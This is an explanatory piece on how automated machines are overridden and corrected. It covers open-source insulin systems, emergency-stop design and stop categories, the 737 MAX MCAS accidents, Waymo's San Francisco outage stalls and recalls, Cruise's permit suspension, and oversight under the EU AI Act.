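The CREATE trial, which Mercedes Burnside and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, gives the strongest evidence of benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 97 people in New Zealand, aged 7 to 70, to either an open-source system (44 people) or a pump and sensor without automated dosing (53 people). They compared how much of the time each group's glucose was between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L during weeks 23 and 24.

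| Group | Time in range at the start | Time in range at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source system | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor only | 57.7% | 54.5% |

Adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimated benefit was 14 percentage points, or about 3 hours 20 minutes more in range each day. The 95% confidence interval ran from 9.2 to 18.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

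Nobody in either group had severe low blood glucose or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin. Two people with the open-source system left the trial because of connection problems. However, 44 people over 24 weeks is only about 20 years of use. By the rule of thumb that applies to software faults, no severe events in 20 years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 per 100 years of use. The researchers also set up and supported the system for participants, and someone who builds one alone may do worse.

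When the control group later switched to the open-source system, its time in range improved too, and the original users kept their gains over 48 weeks. An earlier study by John Lum and colleagues (2021) followed 558 people who were starting to use Loop, another open-source system. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. They reported 18.7 severe low-glucose events per 100 years of use, down from a rate of 181 in the three months before the study. The participants were volunteers and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes, but the study shows that severe events still happen with such systems.

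In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against unauthorised diabetes devices after a user received an insulin overdose. Unauthorised software had converted the sensor's signal into glucose values that were too high, so the dosing system gave too much insulin. A good dosing algorithm can therefore cause harm if another part of a homemade system sends it incorrect data.

In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, which the non-profit organisation Tidepool had developed from Loop. In 2024 the FDA cleared twiist, a commercial pump that uses this software. Owners' modifications can therefore develop into products that a regulator accepts, but the clearances cover only specific versions that an organisation is responsible for maintaining, not software that users build themselves.

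### Risk, testing and reversal

| Case | Who bears the risk | Who can test the result | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked trains | Passengers and the railway | The railway, the manufacturer and independent specialists | Yes, by restoring the stored values |
| Altered diesel pickups | Mostly people who breathe the exhaust | Laboratories with emissions equipment | Partly: the original firmware can return, but missing hardware costs money to replace |
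| openpilot | People in the car and other road users | Researchers can study the code; rare crashes need data from many cars | Usually, by disconnecting the device |
| Open-source insulin delivery | The wearer | The wearer sees glucose readings; trials measure average effects | The wearer can switch it off but cannot withdraw a dose |

An insulin user has a strong reason to notice a bad result and a sensor that reveals it within minutes, while the owner of an altered pickup has neither. This difference explains the outcomes better than the technical method does, since replacing firmware could also make an engine cleaner, and a badly written dosing program could kill its user.

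openpilot is a harder case, because its driver shares the danger with others who have not agreed to it. A driver can notice if the car drifts in its lane on an ordinary day, but not whether a crash has become slightly more likely. Drivers may even become overconfident after months without trouble. There is a good argument for letting owners take such risks on a private track, and a much weaker one for letting them do so on public roads without independent crash data.

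Being able to undo a change limits future harm only if somebody discovers the problem. An owner can unplug a driving device in minutes, but won't do so in time to prevent a crash that nobody expected. Restoring a diesel pickup stops the excess pollution but doesn't remove what the truck has already emitted. The wearer of an insulin system can eat sugar to counter an excessive dose, but only if the sensor is right and the wearer is awake.

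Sometimes one person chooses a modification and another depends on it. Parents set up insulin systems for young children, who cannot judge the risk themselves. Because parents can watch the readings on their own phones and have every reason to respond, their position is much closer to an adult user's than to a pickup owner's. But they need to make sure that a school nurse or babysitter knows how to switch the system off.

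## Physical override: stopping the machine or taking manual control

A babysitter who switches off a child's insulin system is using a physical override. Such an override needs no signing key and usually no network connection, but it helps only if someone can reach it in time and using it makes the machine safer.

### Why the stop circuit should be separate

Designers give the emergency stop its own circuit so that it doesn't depend on the machine's main computer. If a robot arm's computer freezes while the arm is swinging, a stop button that only sends a request to that computer does nothing.

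In a simple emergency stop for a robot arm, a small current flows through the button and holds two power switches closed. Pressing the button interrupts the current, so springs push the switches open and the motors lose power. The brakes on the arm's joints are applied by springs and released by electricity, so the arm holds its position without power. If the contacts of one switch weld together, the other can still cut the power.

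A broken wire in this circuit stops the arm, just as pressing the button does. That may halt production for an hour, but it is safer than a design in which the button has to send a current to stop the arm, because nobody would notice a broken wire until an emergency.

An ABB robot manual, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, describes dedicated safety inputs for stopping the robot, which belong to a design class in which a single fault must not disable the stop. Many newer machines use a separate safety controller instead of simple switches. The controller runs a small program that engineers test more strictly, and it keeps working if the main computer freezes.

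### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to what happens to the motors' power:

- *Category 0* cuts the power immediately.
- *Category 1* uses the power to bring the machine to a standstill, then cuts it.
- *Category 2* brings the machine to a standstill and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop is not necessarily the safest, because it gives up control of the movement. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that an arm can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path. An arm working inside a car body might therefore hit the door frame in a category 0 stop but not in a category 1 stop.

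A category 0 stop can also take longer. A heavy saw blade without a brake may spin for a minute after losing power, whereas a category 1 stop can use the motor to slow it. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts down. But a category 1 stop relies on the motor's drive working until the machine stops. A timer can limit this risk by cutting the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped.

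A Category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, which suits a robot waiting for its next part. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, it must not be used in dangerous situations, because a fault could make the motors move again.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. According to Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives, one person's action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop overrides the machine's other functions and stays in force until somebody resets it by hand. Resetting it must not restart the machine, because the person who resets it may not see a colleague on the far side of the machine.

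An emergency stop is a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure", meaning that guards and sensors should provide most of the protection. Someone whose sleeve is caught in a machine may be unable to reach the button.

### Enabling switches, energy isolation and manual control

A technician who teaches a robot arm a new movement may have to stand beside it while it moves. The technician holds an enabling switch, a three-position grip that lets the arm move only while it is held in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, also limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second during this work.

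A repairer who has to reach inside the machine needs energy isolation, which means disconnecting the power supply, padlocking the switch in the off position, and releasing any energy left in springs, compressed air or raised parts. An emergency stop is not enough, because a colleague could reset it and it may leave some wires live. Eaton, an electrical equipment company, distinguishes an emergency stop from emergency switching off, which disconnects electricity to protect people from shock.

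Manual control replaces the machine's decisions with a person's. A farmer can climb into a self-driving tractor and steer it out of a ditch, which a stop button cannot do. But the farmer needs time to understand the situation, and manual steering may also depend on firmware. If the steering wheel sends electronic signals to a steering controller, a fault in that controller's firmware can disable manual steering too.

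### Safe states for four machines

A safe state is the condition a machine should reach when something interrupts its normal operation. For autonomous cars, California's Department of Motor Vehicles calls this a "minimal risk condition" in its *Order to Adopt* and defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. With other machines, stopping can be dangerous.

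| Machine | What happens if all power goes off | Usual safe state | When that state is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Brakes hold the joints still | Standing still, with the load secured | The arm is pinning somebody against a table |
| Car on a motorway | It coasts and may stop in a traffic lane | Parked away from traffic with warning lights on | A fire engine needs the space |
| Drone | It falls | A controlled landing or a return to its starting point | People are standing on the landing site |
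| Automated insulin pump | Insulin stops | A basic preset dose rate, with an alarm | The wearer's glucose is already too low |

A machine's safe state can change within hours. Pausing insulin protects a wearer whose glucose is falling, but leaving the pump off overnight can cause diabetic ketoacidosis. In many open-source insulin systems, the phone therefore changes the pump's dose rate for only 30 minutes at a time. If the phone fails, the change expires and the pump returns to its preset rate, even if the wearer is asleep.

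If a sensor fails in an autonomous car on a motorway, driving 300 metres to the hard shoulder is risky, but so is stopping at once in front of a lorry. The car's designers need to decide in advance how much equipment must still be working for it to attempt the drive. With a robot arm, rescuers need a way to release the brakes or move the arm by hand, so that they can free a trapped person without restarting the machine.

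### Stopping distances

A factory can protect people with a sensor that stops the robot when somebody approaches. ISO 13855 sets out how far from the danger the sensor's detection zone must begin. The familiar formula is:

S = K × T + C

S is the protective distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from detection until the robot has stopped. C allows for how far a person can reach towards the danger before the sensor detects them. With a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a stopping time of 0.5 seconds and a reach of 0.85 metres:

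S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.65 m

The 2024 edition of the standard keeps the walking speed of 1.6 m/s but splits C into two terms, one for reach and one for further allowances such as measurement error. The example still gives 1.65 metres if the reach is 0.85 metres and no further allowance applies. The right reach depends on the type of sensor and the direction from which people approach. Doubling the stopping time to 1 second would increase the distance to 2.45 metres, so a machine that stops more gently needs more floor space.

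For a car, the braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. At 29 m/s, about 104 km/h, with moderate braking of 3 m/s²:

29² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 140 m

If the command to brake arrives 2 seconds late, the car travels another 58 metres before braking, and the total stopping distance rises to 198 metres. Hard braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the braking distance to about 53 metres, less than the car travels during the delay, but would give a driver following closely very little time to react.

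### The 737 MAX: an override that was not enough

The Boeing 737 MAX, though flown by two pilots and not autonomous, had an automatic function that pilots could override. In two accidents, they still lost control. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The function, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. It did this by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

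The pilots could move the stabiliser back electrically with thumb switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. They could also disconnect the electric motor with two cut-out switches. They then had to turn a wheel beside their seats, which moved the stabiliser through cables.

In its October 2019 final report on the Lion Air accident, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that another crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, used the cut-out switches and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 did not use them. They repeatedly moved the stabiliser back with the thumb switches, but MCAS kept restarting. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and the crew were dealing with several warnings at once.

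The Ethiopian crew did use the cut-out switches, according to the preliminary and final reports of Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2019 and 2022). This stopped MCAS from tilting the stabiliser further, but the existing tilt was enough to force the nose down. The first officer tried the manual wheel and said it was not working. At high speed, the air pressed on the stabiliser so hard that the wheel was very difficult to turn, and pulling back on the control column added to the load.

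The flight recorder shows two short electric movements about half a minute before the crash, which implies that somebody had switched the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed. The Board argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

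The objection has some force, because a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim by hand. But the override was still not a good one, because it required two people to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, control their speed and turn a stiff wheel within a few minutes, while alarms were sounding.

The cut-out switches also made recovery harder in one respect. On earlier 737s, one of the two switches blocked only the automatic commands, so pilots could still use the electric motor themselves. On the MAX, either switch disconnected the motor completely, so stopping the faulty commands also removed the easiest way to undo their effects.

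When the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the aircraft to fly again in 2020, it required changes to MCAS, which now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the column. The revised procedure also warns that turning the wheel may take both pilots and is easier at lower speed.

### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and in traffic lanes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. A count of stops is more plausible, because one car can stop several times. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city,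 according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Autonomous cars generally stop and request human help when they cannot interpret a scene, the safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025). This works when a few cars need help at once, but not when hundreds do. If 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, about 33 remote workers are busy on average. If each car requests help every ten minutes instead, the average rises to 200.

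Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that a surge in requests had delayed its help to the cars and its answers to emergency workers. Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service sooner. His explanation fits Waymo's account, although Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it had for each car.

The delays affected emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand, and emergency workers moved the car in at least two of these.

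Waymo's cars have a built-in manual override that lets a person who reaches one move it, but getting access can take time. In August 2025 an autonomous vehicle became stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. This account comes from *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, which Senator Dave Cortese's office published to promote his bill. Even a quick override takes emergency workers away from the emergency. City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company relied too much on these workers.

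By June 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, though some of those cars may have been parked. The committee's analysis cites research by Bogg and Birrell which found that one person watching continuously can best supervise five to seven vehicles. Waymo's workers answer requests instead, so the finding does not show that Waymo needs six times as many people. A better test of whether it has enough workers would be how quickly they can respond when a whole district loses power.

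### The regulator's letter and California's rules

NHTSA treated the problem as wider than one power failure. In a letter of 8 July 2026, it told developers of driverless cars that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency workers (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA said such scenes were not rare "edge cases" and announced meetings with developers by the end of the month. It set no technical requirement in the letter, but said it would use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns. Later that month, Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled its software because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

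California has more specific rules. Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, has required companies that run driverless vehicles to do the following:

- answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds;
- fit each vehicle with a voice link that reaches a remote worker within 30 seconds;
- make sure the remote worker can immobilise the vehicle, let an emergency worker move it, or make it move as an emergency worker directs;
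- give police and firefighters access to any manual override in the vehicle, and train them to use it;
- tell their vehicles to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency official's request.

Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the voice-link and override requirements. DMV rules adopted in April 2026 also require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised, and let the department limit the size of a company's fleet or the areas, speeds and weather in which it operates, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

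These time limits are short enough to help clear a blocked street but too long to prevent a collision. A car at 29 m/s travels 870 metres in 30 seconds. At a city speed of 11 m/s, it covers about 1.3 kilometres in the two minutes the company has to pass on an order to avoid an area, so the car still has to recognise a fire engine by itself.

Not every robotaxi has a manual override. Zoox builds its cars without a steering wheel, and current law gives emergency workers access to an override only if the vehicle already has one. A new law, SB 1246, covers such vehicles from 1 July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), a remote worker must be able to switch off a commercial vehicle without manual controls, move it as emergency workers direct, or put it into neutral so that they can push it.

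An earlier version of the bill would have required a manual override in every driverless commercial vehicle. The remote alternative is cheaper for companies whose cars have no controls, but it depends on the mobile network. The San Francisco power failure also disrupted mobile networks, so a remote worker might be unable to release a car in the kind of emergency that led to the law. A mechanical release that needed no network would be more reliable. However, the committee doubted that a state could set design requirements for an override, because federal law governs vehicle design.

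SB 1246 also requires companies to send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the technician must be able to move the vehicle by hand or tow it. A company can face a penalty of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Delaying an ambulance for 25 minutes could be fatal to a patient but would not reach that threshold.

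### Obstruction and the right to use an override

People can also stop a robotaxi without any official override. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped Cruise and Waymo cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, to protest against the services' planned expansion. In autumn 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car in the same city and harassed the woman inside. The car stayed still while they blocked it, as it would for any pedestrian, and she could not drive it away.

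A manufacturer cannot remove this weakness just by making the car less cautious, because a car that pushes past a hostile person may also push past a child or a confused pedestrian. When a hostile person blocks the car, it can keep its doors locked, connect the passenger to a remote worker and look for a clear way around, but sometimes the passenger will have to wait for the police.

Who may use an override should depend on what the override does. Anyone in a factory should be able to press an emergency stop, because an unnecessary stop usually causes only a delay. Open access would be a poor choice for an insulin pump, because a stranger or a child could cut off the wearer's insulin. A stop button on the outside of a robotaxi would help somebody trapped under a wheel, but it would also let any passer-by block a junction.

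Moving a machine generally requires more authority than stopping it. Someone who takes control of a two-tonne car can steal it or drive it into a crowd. A passenger should be able to ask a robotaxi to pull over, but only trained staff and emergency workers should drive it.

Identifying those emergency workers is difficult. If every firefighter carries the same key or code, a thief will eventually obtain it. If a remote worker has to approve each use, a network failure can block the override. One compromise is a local control that only lets people push a stationary car, and that records each use. A thief could still misuse it, but could not drive the car away. On a steep hill, emergency workers would still need a tow truck or a trained driver.

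### The stop requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state".

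The words "safe state" matter for an insulin pump whose dosing software counts as high-risk AI. A button that cut off all insulin without an alarm would interrupt the software but endanger the wearer. A better button would end automated dosing and return the pump to its preset rate.

Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The Lion Air crew had switches that could disconnect the motor, but nobody had told them about the function that was moving it. Under Article 14, that lack of information would count as a failure of oversight, even though the switches worked.

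The high-risk duties do not apply yet. When they do, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, tractors and drones covered by the EU's own approval laws, though lawmakers are supposed to take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. Article 14 protects the ability of assigned overseers to stop a system, but gives no such right to a bystander or firefighter.

Article 14 also does not expressly require a separate stop circuit. An on-screen button that only sends a request to the AI system's own software would fail whenever that software froze, so treating it as enough would be a poor reading of the duty to make oversight effective. A manufacturer might still argue for that reading, and technical standards for each kind of machine will have to rule it out explicitly.

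## Changes ordered by regulators and courts

While a stop button acts on one machine, a regulator or court can use a single order to make a company change thousands of machines or take them out of use. For road vehicles in the United States, the usual way to do this is a recall, which NHTSA supervises.

### How a US vehicle recall works

1. *Evidence.* NHTSA collects complaints from drivers and crash reports from companies, runs some tests of its own, and can demand a manufacturer's records. The manufacturer usually knows more, because it has the machines' logs.
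2. *Defect decision.* The manufacturer decides whether the fault is a safety defect. If it decides that it is not, NHTSA can investigate, hear the manufacturer's case and order a recall.
3. *Report.* Within five working days of its decision, the manufacturer must tell NHTSA which vehicles have the defect, what is wrong with them and how it found out.
4. *Interim measure.* While engineers work on a fix, the manufacturer can restrict the machines or advise owners not to drive them.
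5. *Remedy.* The manufacturer must repair the vehicle free of charge, replace it or refund the price. For a software fault, the repair is usually an update.
6. *Notice.* The manufacturer must write to owners, normally within 60 days of its report, even if the remedy is not ready.
7. *Completion.* The manufacturer tells NHTSA how many vehicles have received the remedy, in eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones.
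8. *Review.* If the fault continues, NHTSA can open a recall query, which is an inquiry into whether the remedy works and covers enough vehicles.

A company sometimes begins changing its software before it issues a recall. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 driving systems after minor crashes with obstacles in the road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the defect was in software older than a release of 7 November 2024, so the recall publicly recorded a change that Waymo had begun to make six months earlier.

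### What "voluntary" means

A Waymo spokesperson called the company's spring 2026 flood recall a "voluntary software recall" (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). In its letter about the recall, NHTSA wrote that Waymo would conduct it under federal law (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Both descriptions are correct, because nobody ordered Waymo to decide that its software had a safety defect, but once it had decided, the law required it to report and remedy the defect.

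Manufacturers and NHTSA both have reasons to avoid a formal order. In 1983 the US government sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars, alleging that their rear wheels could lock during braking. The government lost at trial in 1987 and again on appeal in 1988. A manufacturer that fights may win, but only after years of public argument over whether its cars are dangerous, and NHTSA may get no cars repaired in that time.

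NHTSA therefore exerts much of its influence before issuing any order. In January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA officials, Tesla agreed to disable a function that let some of its cars roll slowly through stop signs. Zoox's July 2026 recall over smoke came within weeks of NHTSA's letter to developers of driverless cars, but Zoox may already have been working on the problem. NHTSA also has extra leverage over Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel and need an exemption from federal safety standards, because it can attach conditions to that exemption.

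### Waymo's flood and construction-zone recalls

Waymo's two recalls in spring 2026 show the difference between restricting a machine and correcting it. One concerned flooding (NHTSA recall 26E026) and the other concerned freeway construction zones (26E035). The dates below come from Waymo's reports and NHTSA's letters.

| Date in 2026 | Recall | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Flood | A car drives into floodwater; Waymo restricts driving at risky times and places the same day | Interim limit |
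| From 20 April | Construction | Waymo reviews six Phoenix incidents and limits freeway driving until it has made operational changes | Interim limit |
| 24 April | Flood | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall | Defect decision |
| 1 May | Flood | Waymo reports the defect | Report |
| 11 May | Flood | NHTSA asks for an amended report that describes the remedy | Review |
| 19 May | Construction | Waymo limits freeway driving again, a day after seven Bay Area incidents | Interim limit |
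| 8 June | Construction | The Safety Board decides to recall | Defect decision |
| 12 June | Construction | Waymo reports the defect | Report |
| 16 to 29 June | Construction | Waymo installs new software on all vehicles that can drive without a person | Final remedy |
| 25 June | Construction | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving | Interim limit starts to end |

The flood recall covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo does not appear to have reported a final software remedy, so the recall is incomplete on the public record.

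Waymo's construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles and followed 13 incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made operational changes and then lifted the restriction. The changes may have helped with planned closures in Phoenix, but did not prevent seven incidents in the Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones.

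According to NHTSA's copy of the amended report of 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it may already be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote workers can give more help to a car that has entered one.

NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 17 June in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), after Waymo had begun installing the recall software. The version of Waymo's report that NHTSA received that day described the remedy in general terms, as software improvements and "additional operational protocols". Neither that version nor the amended one includes test results. NHTSA does not normally approve recall software before a manufacturer installs it, so the main check at that stage was Waymo's own testing.

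### Closed lanes again in November

The construction-zone recall was complete by the usual measure by the end of June, because every car had received the remedy. But the problem recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

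On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. It had already stopped freeway driving throughout the United States as an interim limit, but at the end of the month it was still working on a final remedy. The flood recall also has an interim limit but no final remedy.

There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, before the June software, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after it. We can't tell from these counts whether the software made the cars any better, because Waymo had more cars in the autumn and had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need the number of freeway miles and the number of closed lanes that the cars passed correctly. The remedy was still not enough, because the cars continued to enter lanes where people might be working.

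Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, about intersections where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished installing the new software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

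### School buses and the recall query

NHTSA's most direct check on a completed remedy is a recall query, and in November 2026 it opened one into Waymo's earlier recall over school buses. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that its cars would stop or begin to stop for a bus, but could then drive on before the lights went off. Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed the report in December 2025.

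According to The Straits Times, NHTSA is reviewing whether that software failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. The query covers nearly 3,000 vehicles and began about eleven months after the recall report, so cars with a possibly inadequate remedy drove near schools for most of a year before it opened. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was inadequate.

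### Tesla and two million private owners

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Autopilot can steer within a lane and control speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had been investigating since August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall.

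The remedy was an over-the-air update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver activated automatic steering on unsuitable roads, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation, which had found at least 13 fatal crashes where foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. On the same day it opened a recall query into whether the update was adequate, mainly citing continued crashes in updated cars and concerns raised by its own preliminary tests of such cars. In a letter to Tesla the following month, it counted 20 crashes in updated cars. The query was still open in October 2025.

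Waymo owns its cars, so it could bar all of them from flood-prone roads in one day without asking anyone. Tesla relied on about two million owners to install its update, and if only 1% had failed to do so, more than 20,000 cars would have gone without it. Tesla also told NHTSA that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. That choice is hard to defend in a safety remedy, because the drivers most likely to misuse automatic steering are also likely to switch the extra warnings off.

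Another difference is that Waymo had to change how its cars respond to cones, while Tesla had to change how drivers behave. Software can warn a driver or refuse to steer, but it cannot make someone look up from a phone, so a Tesla update can work as its engineers intended and still fail to prevent crashes.

If NHTSA decides that a manufacturer has not adequately remedied a defect, it can hold a hearing and order specific action. This is its strongest power to require a particular change in the cars' behaviour. But NHTSA has to prove its case first, and the cars normally stay on the road in the meantime.

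### Cruise loses its permits

A state that licenses robotaxis can act much faster, because companies need a permit to operate them there. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

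On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over poor internet connections and had not told them what it showed.

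The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads but did not correct their software. Cruise corrected it in November 2023 by recalling 950 vehicles for an update that would keep a car still after a crash of this kind. Cruise had a strong reason to fix the fault, because the DMV would not restore its permit until the company satisfied the department that its cars were safe. Cruise had not resumed driverless service in California when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

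### The freeway ban on Waymo

The DMV restricted Waymo in November 2026 under rules it had adopted that April. It modified the company's permit instead of suspending it, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction took effect on 11 November and bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

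Two incidents prompted the order. Three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another car appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter dates the incidents to 5 and 6 November. KQED places both in the week of the order, which fits better with the three 9 November incidents listed in Waymo's recall.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles before they may return to freeways. The DMV has removed the cars from the roads where they failed, but it has not told Waymo how to write the software.

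The order was a better response than a full suspension would have been, because the cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and more than half a million trips a week could continue on other streets. It also puts the burden of proof on Waymo, whereas in a contested recall NHTSA has to prove the defect. The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving in its other markets too, which the company said was "to evaluate our performance" (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

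A robotaxi company in California also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge passengers. CPUC (2026) approved one Waymo filing on 14 August, more than six months after the company first submitted it. The CPUC can therefore restrict the business even when the DMV is satisfied with the driving.

### Insulin pumps and the FDA

Taking a machine out of use can be the wrong remedy when a person's life depends on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore distinguishes between a removal, where the manufacturer takes a medical device away, and a correction, where the manufacturer repairs, adjusts or relabels the device without moving it elsewhere. A manufacturer that does either to reduce a health risk must normally report it to the FDA within 10 working days.

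In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care corrected a phone app for one of its insulin pumps by releasing a new version and telling users to install it. Users kept their pumps. The earlier version could crash and restart repeatedly, and the resulting wireless communication drained the pump's battery until the pump stopped delivering insulin. By 15 April 2024 the company had received 224 reports of injury and none of death.

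Most such corrections are voluntary in the same sense as a car recall. If a device is likely to cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and to warn users, and can then order a recall. By law, the recall order cannot cover devices that individual patients already have, but the FDA can order the manufacturer to notify those patients. Under a separate power, it can require the manufacturer to repair or replace a badly designed device or refund its price.

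### Market surveillance in the European Union

In the European Union, national market surveillance authorities check products that are already on sale. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 gives them their general powers, which cover products such as robot vacuums and factory machinery. An authority can require a manufacturer to bring a product into line with the law, withdraw it from sale, or recall it from users. If the manufacturer does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the product.

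Suppose a robot mower's blade keeps turning when somebody lifts the machine, although the safety rules require it to stop. The authority can order the manufacturer to make the blade stop, and the manufacturer can choose between new firmware and a new sensor. The authority can demand this behaviour because the law already requires it. It has a weaker case against a mower that only cuts the grass unevenly.

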